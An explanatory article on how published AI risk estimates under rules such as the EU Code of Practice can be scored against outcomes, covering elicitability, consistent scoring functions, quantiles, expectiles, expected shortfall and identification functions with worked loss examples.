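# Which AI Risk Estimates Can Be Scored Against Outcomes

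## Risk estimates and what it means to score them

A risk estimate is a prediction of how likely, frequent or severe some harm will be. AI developers publish these estimates when they release a model or start using one internally, partly by choice and partly because governments ask for them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien et al.) cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which all call for reports on the risks of internal use, including any that remain after safeguards.

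Scoring an estimate means comparing it with what happened afterwards and expressing the comparison as a number. A regulator might want to score a developer's published figure to decide how far to trust the next one, and the developer's own safety staff might want to know whether the figure was good. Some figures can't be scored clearly because nobody recorded the outcome or because the wording didn't define what would count as one. For certain quantities, it is mathematically impossible to design a scoring rule under which the true figure does best, however much data comes in.

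### Outcomes, functionals and scores

An outcome is the quantity observed after the forecaster has fixed the estimate, such as the dollars lost in a quarter or whether a defined incident occurred. Until then, a probability distribution describes the uncertainty by assigning probabilities to the possible outcomes. Few organisations publish a whole distribution. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) lists the usual reasons for issuing a single number instead, including decision making, reporting requirements, ease of communication and tradition. Such a number is a functional of the distribution, meaning a value computed from it, such as the mean. The report is the number the forecaster gives. It can differ from the true value of the functional because the forecaster misjudged the distribution or gave a lower number to look better.

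A scoring function S(x, y) takes a report x and an outcome y and returns a penalty. Squared error, (x − y)², is the most popular one in academic work by Gneiting's count; absolute error, |x − y|, comes next. With n forecasts and n outcomes the evaluator averages the penalties:

S̄ = (1/n) Σ S(xᵢ, yᵢ)

A lower score is better. Losses count as positive numbers, so a loss of 50 is worse than a loss of 1.

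A score is meaningful only if the outcomes are held out, meaning that the forecaster did not see or use them when making the estimate. Someone who already knows the quarter's loss can report it and receive no penalty. For the primary analysis in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI's researchers froze their predictions before they inspected the measurements from real use.

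### What developers and regulators state

The easiest figure to check is a rate, which is the average obtained by marking each message 1 if a behaviour occurs and 0 if it does not. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI pre-registered predictions for its GPT-5.4 Thinking model of how often 20 types of undesirable behaviour would occur in use, as frequencies per 100,000. The predictions were not final at the release, because they incorporated a later update to the method, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

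The probability of a defined event looks similar to a rate, but there is far less data to score it against. One hypothesis in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* is that no novel misaligned behaviour will occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above about 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000. The paper predicts this without attaching a probability, but the event is precise enough for a forecaster to give it a probability of 5% or 20%, and measurement after release would show whether it occurred. Each release would provide only one yes-or-no result for scoring that probability, compared with a great many messages for checking a rate.

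An expected loss accounts for severity as well as probability. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks in which the attackers use AI. Each model estimates the expected annual loss in US dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. The researchers call their results illustrative and warn against taking them as forecasts.

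The same work also contains quantiles. A quantile, called value at risk in finance, is the loss level that is not exceeded with a stated probability. Murray and colleagues put interquartile ranges, from the 25% to the 75% quantile, around their estimates. These ranges describe the spread of the experts' beliefs about the *average* annual loss, which nobody ever observes. The actual loss in a given year may fall far outside the range even if every expert was right about the average. To be checked directly against a year's losses, a quantile would have to describe the distribution of that year's losses.

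Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases, such as the worst 5%. It comes from finance, where, as Acerbi and Tasche (2002) recall in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, its proponents offered it as a remedy for the deficiencies of value at risk. Value at risk is a quantile, so it marks where the bad tail begins but doesn't measure how bad the tail is. Expected shortfall appeals to people worried about AI catastrophes because it rises when the worst cases get worse.

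The EU Code has done more to bring about forecast dates than any other kind of risk estimate. The Code is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models, is the part of the Code relevant to risk estimates. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must define measurable tiers of systemic risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), the signatory then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate may be a time range or a probability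 distribution, and the signatory must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

Of the two permitted forms, a probability distribution is more useful to a scorer than a date range. Suppose a developer writes "between mid-2027 and the end of 2028" and its model crosses the line in January 2029. The miss counts against the developer if the range was meant to hold with 95% probability, but it is unremarkable if the range was meant to hold with 50%. Without a stated percentage, the range is compatible with almost any date. A distribution states the probabilities, and scoring can start before the crossing because each passing date settles whether the crossing has happened by then.

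The forecasts are becoming more formal. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a meeting of the Code's signatories at which the Commission discussed structured methods for forecasting these dates and considered aggregate forecasts for the whole industry. Pooling the forecasts would need some care, because each signatory writes its own tiers and two developers who both name 2028 may mean different thresholds. The outcome being forecast is also a capability, so even a perfectly accurate date would show a regulator when a model will be able to do something dangerous but not how much harm will follow.

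Measure 3.4 covers harm itself, and under it signatories estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may give a probability distribution, a matrix of the form "X-Y%" by "X-Y EUR damage", a pair of words such as "unlikely" and "high", or a single word such as "moderate". Verbal ratings are common in practice. For example, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in August 2026.

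Two other provisions of the Code point towards scoring. Measure 3.5 obliges signatories to monitor their models after release, which can provide data on outcomes. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* records that the AI Office discussed using such real-world information at a meeting on 17 July 2026. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the assessments, and mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one consideration. A developer can know that accuracy only by comparing its earlier estimates with what happened.

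### Event, exposure and period

Before an estimate can be scored, it has to specify what counts as the event, how much activity it covers and over what period. A forecast of a 40% chance of rain can leave this unclear. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) gives several possible readings: it rained at some point on 40% of similar days in the past, it will rain for about 40% of the day (so the chance of some rain that day is close to 100%), or rain is certain to fall on 40% of the region. A dry afternoon is evidence against some of these readings and consistent with others.

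The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola and colleagues show that "probability" in this definition leaves the event unspecified, as the rain forecast does. The event could be that a particular interaction with an AI system causes harm, or that some interaction causes harm during the year. The first probability is usually small, while the second accumulates across all users and days.

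The chance of serious harm can be tiny per interaction but large over a year. If each interaction independently has a chance p of serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm over n interactions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in ten million, a service with 1 million interactions a year has a 9.5% chance of at least one serious harm in that year. The chance is 63% with 10 million interactions and above 99.99% with 100 million. The developer of the largest service could therefore truthfully report the risk of serious harm as "one in ten million" per interaction or "almost certain" over the year.

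An evaluator would score the rate per interaction against the share of interactions that went wrong, and the annual probability against whether the harm occurred that year. The annual figure also depends on usage. If traffic is ten times what the developer expected, an annual forecast can be badly wrong even though the model behaved exactly as predicted, while the rate per interaction would still hold as long as the new users resemble the old ones. An evaluator should therefore ask for the rate to judge a developer's knowledge of its model, but needs the annual figure and a forecast of usage to know what society will face.

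Gasiola and colleagues worry that developers will pick whichever interpretation of probability suits them, a practice they call "risk hacking". For example, a strict frequentist equates probability with observed frequency, so a harm that has not yet occurred has probability zero, which gives a developer who holds this view a reason to collect little data. A Bayesian starts from a prior belief and ends with a figure above zero. They also mention developers who report an upper confidence bound out of caution. This may be sensible policy, but an evaluator who scores the bound as a best estimate will penalize the developer for its caution, so the developer has to declare which of the two it is giving. Gasiola and colleagues prefer estimates under several interpretations to a single official one, which also works for scoring if each estimate is labelled with its type and interpretation.

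The definition of the event is often the weakest part of a risk estimate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition behind them. Two honest observers could therefore disagree about whether an incident had caused "severe" harm. The Code's numerical example gives a percentage range and a range of damage in euros, but no period or volume of use. A scorable estimate would be, for example, a 2% probability that attacks using a given model cause more than $40 million of insured losses in the EU between 1 January and 31 March 2027, as recorded in a named claims database.

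### A quarterly loss and its five summaries

Suppose the event, the exposure and the period are fixed, and the outcome is one company's loss from AI incidents in one quarter. The loss is $0 with probability 0.90, $1 million with probability 0.08 and $50 million with probability 0.02. Even if the company knew this distribution exactly, it could give several different numbers as "the risk".

| Functional | How to compute it | Value |
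|---|---|---|
| Mean (expected loss) | 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 50 | 1.08 |
| Median (50% quantile) | Smallest loss with at least 50% of the probability at or below it | 0 |
| 95% quantile (value at risk) | Smallest loss with at least 95% of the probability at or below it | 1 |
| Expected shortfall at 95% | (0.03 × 1 + 0.02 × 50) / 0.05 | 20.6 |
| Probability of a loss of 50 | Read off directly | 0.02 |

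The 95% quantile is 1 because a loss of 0 covers only 90% of the probability, and adding the loss of 1 takes the total to 98%. The expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Disasters make up 2 percentage points of that 5% and minor incidents make up the other 3, so disasters get a weight of 0.02 and minor incidents 0.03.

Whether to split the minor incidents this way depends on the definition of expected shortfall, and the choice changes the result. Acerbi and Tasche note that most definitions agree when losses vary continuously but may differ when the distribution has jumps, as this one does. Averaging all losses at or above the 95% quantile gives 1.08 / 0.10 = 10.8. Averaging only the losses strictly above it gives 50. If companies report an "average loss in the tail" without giving the formula, two with identical risks could report figures that differ by a factor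 of nearly five.

The five numbers also respond to different changes. If the loss from the disaster is 500 instead of 50, the mean rises from 1.08 to 10.08 and the expected shortfall from 20.6 to 200.6. The median stays at 0, the probability of a disaster at 0.02, and the 95% quantile at 1, so a board that saw only the quantile would not know that the potential loss had grown.

A score has to be averaged over many outcomes before it can separate a good forecaster from a lucky one. In nine quarters out of ten the loss is 0, so a forecaster who reported 0 has a squared error of 0, while one who reported the true mean of 1.08 has a squared error of about 1.17. The second forecaster scores better when there is a loss, and the difference is largest in a disaster, but the chance of going 20 quarters, or five years, without a disaster is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

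More data will not help, however, if nobody said which of the five numbers was wanted. Gneiting showed this by simulating a volatile asset price and three forecasters. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the data and always forecast the true mean for the next day. The "optimist" always forecast 5, and the "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. After 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had the lowest absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist had the lowest relative error (the miss divided by the forecast), at 0.87 against the statistician's 0.97.

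The statistician had sound knowledge but reported the mean, whereas the median minimises expected absolute error. The asset price was skewed, with many small values and a few large ones, so its median was less than half its mean. When Gneiting had a fourth forecaster with the same knowledge report the median, the absolute error fell to 0.86. Losses from AI incidents are likely to be skewed in the same direction, and more strongly. In the quarterly example, one company could report 0 and another 1.08, both correctly, and the choice of score would determine which looked like the better forecaster.

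Gneiting's remedy is to give the forecaster proper instructions, in one of two ways. The evaluator can publish the scoring function beforehand and let the forecaster work out which number minimises the expected penalty. Or the evaluator can ask for a particular functional, such as the mean or the 95% quantile, and score it with a function that fits it. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) describes the same choice and leaves it to the decision maker, who knows either which number the decision needs or how harmful an inaccurate one would be. AI regulators will mostly use the second method, which works only if there is a scoring function that fits the functional they ask for.

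## Elicitability: scores that reward the true value

A scoring function is strictly consistent for a functional if reporting the functional's true value gives a lower expected penalty than reporting any other value. A functional is elicitable if it has at least one strictly consistent scoring function.

To write this as a formula, let F be the distribution of the outcome Y, let T(F) be the true value of the functional, and let E stand for the expected value when Y follows F. A scoring function S is consistent for T if

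E S(T(F), Y) ≤ E S(x, Y)

for every report x and every distribution F in the class under consideration. It is strictly consistent if the two sides are equal only when x = T(F). Without the word "strictly", the definition would admit useless scores. A rule that gives every report a penalty of 7 is consistent for every functional, because the truth does no worse than anything else, but it gives nobody a reason to report the truth.

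The inequality has to hold for every F in the class because the evaluator doesn't know which distribution is correct. The evaluator fixes one formula in advance, and it has to lead each company to a number that matches its risks, whether they are small or large.

Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, trace the idea to Kent Osband's 1985 thesis and the word "elicitable" to Lambert, Pennock and Shoham (2008). Gneiting credits the term "consistent" to Murphy and Daan (1985). In a 2011 journal article, he worked out which scoring functions are consistent for several common functionals. He also pointed out that expected shortfall is not elicitable. Frongillo and Waggoner, in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, say this caught the attention of researchers in finance.

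### Scores for whole distributions

An older theory deals with forecasters who report a whole distribution. A scoring rule penalises the forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if every other distribution would give a higher expected penalty.

Gneiting shows that any consistent scoring function can be turned into a proper scoring rule by computing the functional from the forecast distribution and scoring that number. The resulting rule is usually not strictly proper, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains, because many distributions share the same value of the functional. In the earlier example, a company's quarterly loss is $0, $1 million or $50 million, with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. One analyst forecasts exactly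 this distribution. Another forecasts a loss of $1.08 million every quarter with certainty, although that loss never occurs. Both distributions have a mean of $1.08 million, so squared error applied to the mean gives the two analysts the same score every quarter, because it tests only whether the mean is right.

### Means and event probabilities

For the mean, squared error is strictly consistent. The proof takes a few lines. Write m for the true mean and split the error of a report x into two parts:

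x − Y = (x − m) + (m − Y)

Squaring gives

(x − Y)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − Y) + (m − Y)²

Now take the expected value. The middle term disappears, because the expected value of m − Y is zero. The last term becomes the variance of Y, which is the expected squared distance from the mean. What remains is

E (x − Y)² = (x − m)² + Var(Y)

The forecaster cannot affect the variance. Only (x − m)² depends on the report, and it is zero at the true mean and positive everywhere else.

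In the quarterly example the variance is 48.91, so a report of the true value, 1.08, has an expected penalty of 48.91. A report of 0 has an expected penalty of 50.08. The true value therefore scores better on average, but the gap of 1.17 is small compared with the variance, so luck can hide it for a long time.

The proof assumes that the variance is finite. If a loss has a finite mean and an infinite variance, every report has an infinite expected squared error and the score can't separate them. Other scores still can. Savage showed in 1971 that, under some regularity conditions, the consistent scoring functions for the mean are the Bregman functions. Each one starts from a convex function φ, meaning one whose curve bends upwards, and charges a penalty of

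S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

On a graph of φ, the penalty is the height of the curve above its tangent line at the report x, measured at the outcome y. A strictly convex curve lies above its tangent everywhere except at the point of contact, so the penalty is zero only when the report equals the outcome. If φ(x) = x², the penalty is the squared error.

Ziegel (2025), in *Point predictions and elicitability*, gives a short proof that reporting the true mean m minimizes the expected penalty for every strictly convex φ. Reporting x instead of m raises the expected penalty by φ(m) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(m − x). This is again the height of the curve above its tangent at x, now measured at m, and it is positive unless x = m. She also gives a function, φ(y) = y²/(1 + |y|), that works for every distribution with a finite mean, even if its variance is infinite.

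A regulator benefits from having a whole family of scores to choose from. Squared error penalizes overstatements and understatements of the same size equally, and Savage proved that it and its multiples are the only symmetric Bregman functions. Choosing φ(x) = −ln x gives QLIKE, which econometricians regularly use for variance forecasts, according to *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026). QLIKE is y/x + ln x, omitting terms that don't depend on the report x.

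In the quarterly example, suppose one company reports 0.50 and another reports 1.80, when the truth is 1.08 for both. Under squared error, the low report's loss is 0.34 higher than the loss from reporting the truth, and the high report's is 0.52 higher. Under QLIKE, the differences are 0.39 for the low report and 0.11 for the high one. Strict consistency guarantees that the truth scores better than either report, but it doesn't determine which of the two reports scores better. A regulator who is more worried about understated risk could therefore use QLIKE without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate.

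The probability of an event is the mean of an outcome y that is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The squared error of a forecast p is then the Brier score, (p − y)². If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest at p = q.

The other standard choice is the log score, which is −ln p if the event occurs and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Frongillo and Waggoner explain that it works because reporting p instead of the true probability q worsens the expected score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise.

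The Brier and log scores treat small probabilities very differently. The true probability of the $50 million loss is 0.02. If a company reports 0.001, it understates the probability twentyfold, but its expected Brier score is only 1.8% worse than if it had reported the truth (0.01996 against 0.0196). Its expected log score is 42% worse (0.139 against 0.098). If the company reports 0, its expected Brier score is 0.02, while its expected log score is infinite, because the loss has a nonzero chance of happening and −ln 0 is infinite. I think both properties matter for catastrophic risks, because the Brier score barely separates "one in fifty" from "impossible", and under the log score a single event can outweigh the rest of a forecaster's record.

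### Quantiles and expectiles

The standard score for a quantile is the pinball loss. For the 95% quantile it charges 0.95 for every dollar by which the outcome exceeds the report, and 0.05 for every dollar by which the outcome falls short of it. For a general level α, the formula is

S(x, y) = α(y − x) if y > x, and (1 − α)(x − y) otherwise

To see why this leads to the quantile, consider raising the report by one dollar. With probability P(Y ≤ x) the report was already high enough, and the extra dollar costs 1 − α. With probability P(Y > x) the report was too low, and the extra dollar saves α. The expected change is

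(1 − α) P(Y ≤ x) − α P(Y > x) = P(Y ≤ x) − α

Raising the report lowers the expected pinball loss until the probability of a loss at or below the report reaches α, which happens at the α-quantile. In the quarterly example, the expected pinball loss at the 95% level is 1.026 for a report of 0, 0.976 for a report of 1 and 2.446 for a report of 50. It is lowest at 1, the true 95% quantile.

Quantiles also have a family of consistent scoring functions. Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000) showed that, under regularity conditions, these are the functions that apply the pinball loss to g(x) and g(y) instead of x and y, where g never decreases. For the score to be strictly consistent, g must strictly increase. If g is the logarithm, an error by a factor of two receives the same penalty at $1 million as at $1 billion. Ziegel points out that a bounded g makes the expected penalty finite for every distribution,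 so quantiles remain elicitable even when the losses have no finite mean.

A quantile may not be unique when a distribution has gaps. The loss in the example is at most $1 million with probability exactly 0.98, and the next possible loss is $50 million. Every number from 1 to 50 is therefore a 98% quantile under Gneiting's definition, and all of them have the same expected pinball loss, 0.978. A company could truthfully report either $1 million or $50 million. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing another level or by specifying that the smallest quantile counts, although the score would still not enforce that convention.

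An expectile is to the mean what a quantile is to the median. The τ-expectile is the number x at which

τ × (expected amount by which Y exceeds x) = (1 − τ) × (expected amount by which Y falls below x)

The expectile's standard score is squared error with unequal weights, τ(x − y)² when the outcome y exceeds the report x and (1 − τ)(x − y)² when it doesn't. At τ = 0.5 this is half the squared error, and the expectile is the mean. In the quarterly example, the 95% expectile is about $14.0 million. If the disaster costs $500 million instead of $50 million, the expectile rises to about $140 million, while the 95% quantile stays at $1 million.

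Expectiles appeal to theorists because, as Nolde and Ziegel describe them, they are the only risk measures that are both elicitable and coherent. Coherence requires, among other things, that merging two portfolios never increases the total risk. But expectiles are hard for a regulator to explain. A board would understand a quantile described as "a loss we will stay below in 95% of quarters", but not an expectile described as "a loss such that the expected excess above it is one nineteenth of the expected distance below it". The level τ is also hard to choose. For a normal distribution, an expectile needs τ = 0.99855 to roughly match the 99% quantile.

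Other elicitable functionals include moments, such as the mean of Y², and ratios of moments (*Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, 2015). Osband also showed that if a functional is elicitable, so is any one-to-one transformation of it, because the evaluator can convert the report back before scoring it. A developer can therefore state odds instead of a probability, or the logarithm of an expected loss instead of the expected loss itself.

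### Scores that do not match the question

*On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) makes the general point that the choice of score determines what kind of forecasting it encourages, as well as how performance looks. A mismatched score encourages false reports. Suppose a regulator asks for the expected quarterly loss and scores the answers by absolute error. A company that reports 0 has an expected penalty of

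0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.08

A company that reports the true mean, 1.08, has an expected penalty of

0.90 × 1.08 + 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.02 × 48.92 ≈ 1.96

The false report scores much better because absolute error is lowest at the median, which is 0. Collecting more quarters of data would make the regulator more confident in the wrong company.

Event probabilities have the same problem. If an event has a 2% chance, reporting 0 gives an expected absolute error of 0.02, while reporting 2% gives 0.0392. For any event with a probability below one half, reporting 0 minimizes the expected absolute error. Ranking developers by the average absolute gap between their probabilities and the outcomes, coded as 0 or 1, would therefore reward them for assigning zero probability to every unlikely risk.

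For each score, the table shows the report of the quarterly loss that minimises the expected penalty. The forecaster's knowledge is the same in every row.

| Score | Penalty | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | \|x − y\| | 0 |
| Pinball loss at 95% | 0.95 or 0.05 per unit of error | 1 |
| Squared error | (x − y)² | 1.08 |
| Expectile score at 95% | 0.95(x − y)² or 0.05(x − y)² | 14.0 |
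| Squared error weighted by the loss | y(x − y)² | 46.4 |
| Relative error | \|(x − y)/x\| | 50 |

Gneiting proved that weighting a score by the outcome changes the functional for which it is consistent. Even a careful regulator can easily make the mistake of multiplying each squared error by the size of the loss, so that forecasts count for more in the quarters when something went badly wrong. Quarters without a loss then have a weight of zero, so the forecaster can ignore them. The best report becomes the mean of Y² divided by the mean of Y, or 50.08 / 1.08 ≈ 46.4, which is 43 times the expected loss.

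The same effect explains why the statistician, the optimist and the pessimist ranked differently under different scores in Gneiting's simulation of an asset price. The statistician reported the true mean, which was the best forecast under squared error. The best forecast was 0.455 times the mean under absolute error and 2.366 times the mean under relative error. The optimist's high forecasts happened to score better on relative error than the true mean did.

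A fourth score, absolute percentage error, divides the forecast's error by the outcome. It produced the most lopsided result, with the pessimist's average about one eighteenth of the statistician's. When the price was close to zero, even a modest forecast was wrong by an enormous percentage, while a forecast close to zero could hardly be wrong by more than 100%. The best strategy was therefore to forecast a price close to zero every time. A forecaster who always reported 0.0000000001 had an average error of 1.00, against 258,000 for the statistician. Yet in the surveys of businesses and other organisations that Gneiting collected from 1995 onwards, between 44% and 52% of respondents used this score.

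Ziegel reran the simulation for a course in 2025 and got the same reversals. The pessimist had a lower absolute error than the statistician (0.94 versus 0.95), and the optimist had a lower relative error than the statistician (0.86 versus 0.97).

Matching the score to the functional is necessary but may not be enough, because the theory assumes a forecaster who cares only about the expected penalty. A developer may also gain from publishing a low figure. Suppose its true expected loss is m, it reports x, it gains b for each unit taken off the report, and the squared error has weight w. The developer then minimises w(x − m)² + bx, and its best report is m − b/(2w). Any outside gain therefore produces some understatement, because a small departure from the truth barely raises the squared error. With b = 1 and w = 1, a company whose true expected loss is 1.08 would report 0.58, and doubling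 w would halve the understatement.

Frongillo and Waggoner note that winner-take-all forecasting competitions also distort reports. If two companies with the quarterly loss above compete on squared error for a single quarter, and one reports 1.08 and the other 0, the company that reports 0 wins with probability 0.90. An evaluator who wants truthful reports has to base the reward on the score itself rather than on who came first.

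### Mixtures and the limits of scoring

Some functionals have no strictly consistent score. The usual way to show this is with mixtures of distributions. Suppose a developer gives a new safeguard a 30% chance of failing. Losses follow the distribution F if it works and G if it fails, so the developer's overall distribution is the mixture 0.7F + 0.3G.

If a functional is elicitable and has the same value t for F and for G, it must also have the value t for every mixture of them. The argument is short. For a mixture with weight λ on G, the expected penalty of any report x is

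(1 − λ) E_F S(x, Y) + λ E_G S(x, Y)

The report t minimises the expected penalty under both F and G, so it also minimises their weighted sum, which is the expected penalty under the mixture. A strictly consistent score has its minimum only at the true value, so the true value for the mixture must be t. This property is called having convex level sets, meaning that the set of distributions that share a value contains all their mixtures. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) credits this condition to Osband.

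The mean passes, because if losses average $3 million whether or not the safeguard works, they average $3 million overall. Quantiles pass too, because if 95% of the probability lies at or below t in both cases, 95% of it lies there in the mixture.

The variance fails. An outcome that is certain to be 0 has a variance of 0, and so has an outcome that is certain to be 10. In their even mixture, the outcome is 0 or 10 with equal probability, the mean is 5 and every outcome lies 5 away from it, so the variance is 25. The contradiction is visible in the penalties themselves. A strictly consistent score for the variance would have to satisfy

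S(0, 0) < S(25, 0) and S(0, 10) < S(25, 10)

because 0 is the true variance in each of the two certain cases. Averaging these inequalities shows that a report of 0 also beats a report of 25 when the outcome is 0 or 10 with equal probability. But there 25 is the truth. No formula for S can escape this, however complicated.

The example doesn't require certainty. Ziegel uses two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 1, whose even mixture has variance 1.25. The failure comes from the difference in means, which adds spread to the mixture but not to either part.

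The certain 0 and the certain 10 also show that no score can elicit the width of an interquartile range. The width is 0 in both cases, but it is 10 in the even mixture, where the 25% quantile is 0 and the 75% quantile is 10. If developers publish both ends of the range, an evaluator can score each end with a pinball loss. If they publish only the width, as in "our estimate is accurate to within $10 million", no score can reward them for reporting the true width. Expected shortfall also fails the mixture condition, even though many people would like to check it more than any other figure.

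Convex level sets do not guarantee that a functional is elicitable. The mode, which is the most likely value, has convex level sets because if two distributions peak at the same value, so does any mixture of them. Frongillo and Waggoner recount that researchers had long suspected the mode was not elicitable before Heinrich proved it in 2014 for outcomes on a continuous scale. With a finite list of outcomes, the mode can be elicited by giving a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. So when developers forecast dates under the EU Code, an evaluator can't elicit the most likely moment at which a model will cross a capability tier, but can elicit the most likely quarter.

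Anyone who needs a new risk measure can start from the score and define the measure as the report that minimises the expected penalty. The measure is then elicitable, provided that the minimum is unique. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) introduces several new measures of this kind.

### Asking for more than one number

The variance becomes elicitable if the forecaster reports the mean along with it. The reason is that Var(Y) is the mean of Y² minus the square of the mean of Y, and both of these means are elicitable. For a reported mean a and a reported variance v, the implied mean of Y² is v + a². The evaluator can score the pair with

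S(a, v, y) = (a − y)² + (v + a² − y²)²

The expected value of the first square is lowest when a is the true mean. The expected value of the second is lowest when v + a² is the true mean of Y², so if a is the true mean, v must be the true variance.

Mixtures no longer cause a contradiction. The certain 0 now has the report (0, 0) and the certain 10 has (10, 0). Because these reports differ, the condition doesn't apply to the mixture of the two distributions, whose report is (5, 25).

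This particular score is a poor choice for losses with rare disasters. In the quarterly example the true mean of Y² is 50.08, so a truthful company has a penalty of about 2,500 in a quarter without a loss and about 6 million in a quarter with a disaster. The average would depend almost entirely on how many disasters happened to occur. Frongillo and Kash, in *On Elicitation Complexity*, give other scores for the same pair, including

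S(a, v, y) = e^(−v) ((a − y)² − v − 1)

in which the squared outcome is the highest power. The exponential makes this score sensitive to the units, however. With a variance of 49, e^(−v) is so small that the penalty near the truth is practically zero, and the evaluator would have to rescale the losses first.

An evaluator can instead score one report against two outcomes. If Y₁ and Y₂ are independent and have the same distribution, the expected value of (Y₁ − Y₂)²/2 is the variance, so the evaluator can ask for the variance alone and score it by its squared error from (Y₁ − Y₂)²/2. Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, warn that this needs a much stronger assumption about the available data. Two messages sampled from the same week of traffic may come close to meeting that assumption, but two quarterly losses probably don't if the developer replaced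 its model in between.

The elicitation complexity of a functional is the smallest k for which a forecaster can give an elicitable report of k numbers from which the evaluator can compute the functional. The mean has a complexity of 1. The variance has a complexity of 2, and so does expected shortfall, which is reported with a quantile. A set of k different quantiles has a complexity of k. The mode of a continuous outcome has infinite complexity.

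A functional can have a complexity of 1 without being elicitable. Frongillo and Kash give the example of the squared mean, with possible outcomes of −1, 0 and 1. Its complexity is 1 because the evaluator can ask for the mean and square it. It is not elicitable because it fails the mixture condition. A certain −1 and a certain 1 both have a squared mean of 1, but their even mixture has a squared mean of 0. Researchers differ on whether computing the functional from another reported number should count. Fissler and Ziegel require the functional itself to be one of the reported numbers, which gives the squared mean a complexity of 2. Lambert and colleagues require every reported number to be elicitable on its own.

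Whatever the definition, a forecaster who reports the whole distribution supplies enough to compute every functional, and a strictly proper scoring rule can score that report. A figure that is not elicitable therefore can't be scored on its own, but the forecaster's knowledge can still be checked. When only a few outcomes are possible, the whole distribution is easy to report. With n outcomes, n − 1 probabilities determine it, because all n add up to 1. In the quarterly example, a company that reports the probabilities of a $1 million loss and a $50 million loss has given the evaluator enough to compute the mean, the variance, every quantile and the expected shortfall. For real losses, a forecaster could similarly report probabilities for broad bands of damage, though this would not distinguish the losses within a band.

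Counting the numbers a forecaster must report only makes sense if there are limits on how the forecaster may encode them. In principle, a single real number has enough digits to store an entire distribution. An evaluator could decode the number and score the distribution, which would give every functional a complexity of 1. Frongillo and Kash rule this out by allowing only reports that have an identification function, which is a function of the report and the outcome whose expected value is zero exactly when the report is true.

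## Identifiability: testing one set of estimates on its own

A score is hard to interpret without another set of estimates to compare it with. In the quarterly example, a company that truthfully reports its expected loss of $1.08 million has an expected squared error of 48.91. All of that error comes from the variance of the losses, which the evaluator doesn't know. An average score of 49 could therefore come from a truthful company with volatile losses or a careless company with steady ones.

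An identification function V(x, y) makes it possible to test a single forecaster, because its expected value is zero only for a true report:

E V(x, Y) = 0 if and only if x = T(F)

As with scores, this has to hold for every distribution F in the class considered. A functional is identifiable if it has an identification function. The evaluator averages V over the forecaster's record and checks whether the average is further from zero than would be likely by chance.

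| Functional | V(x, y) when y ≤ x | V(x, y) when y > x |
|---|---|---|
| Event probability (y is 0 or 1) | x − y | x − y |
| Mean | x − y | x − y |
| α-quantile | 1 − α | −α |
| τ-expectile | (1 − τ)(x − y) | τ(x − y) |

With these formulas, a positive expected V means that the report is too high, and a negative one means that it is too low. A company that reports 0.50 as its expected quarterly loss has an expected V of 0.50 − 1.08 = −0.58, so its losses exceed its report by an average of $580,000 a quarter. For a quantile, the expected V is P(Y ≤ x) − α, so a 95% quantile can be tested by checking whether losses exceed the report 5% of the time.

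The average of V is not useful for ranking forecasters, because overstatements and understatements cancel. Someone whose forecast of the mean is $5 million too high in one quarter and $5 million too low in the next has the same expected average as someone who is right both times.

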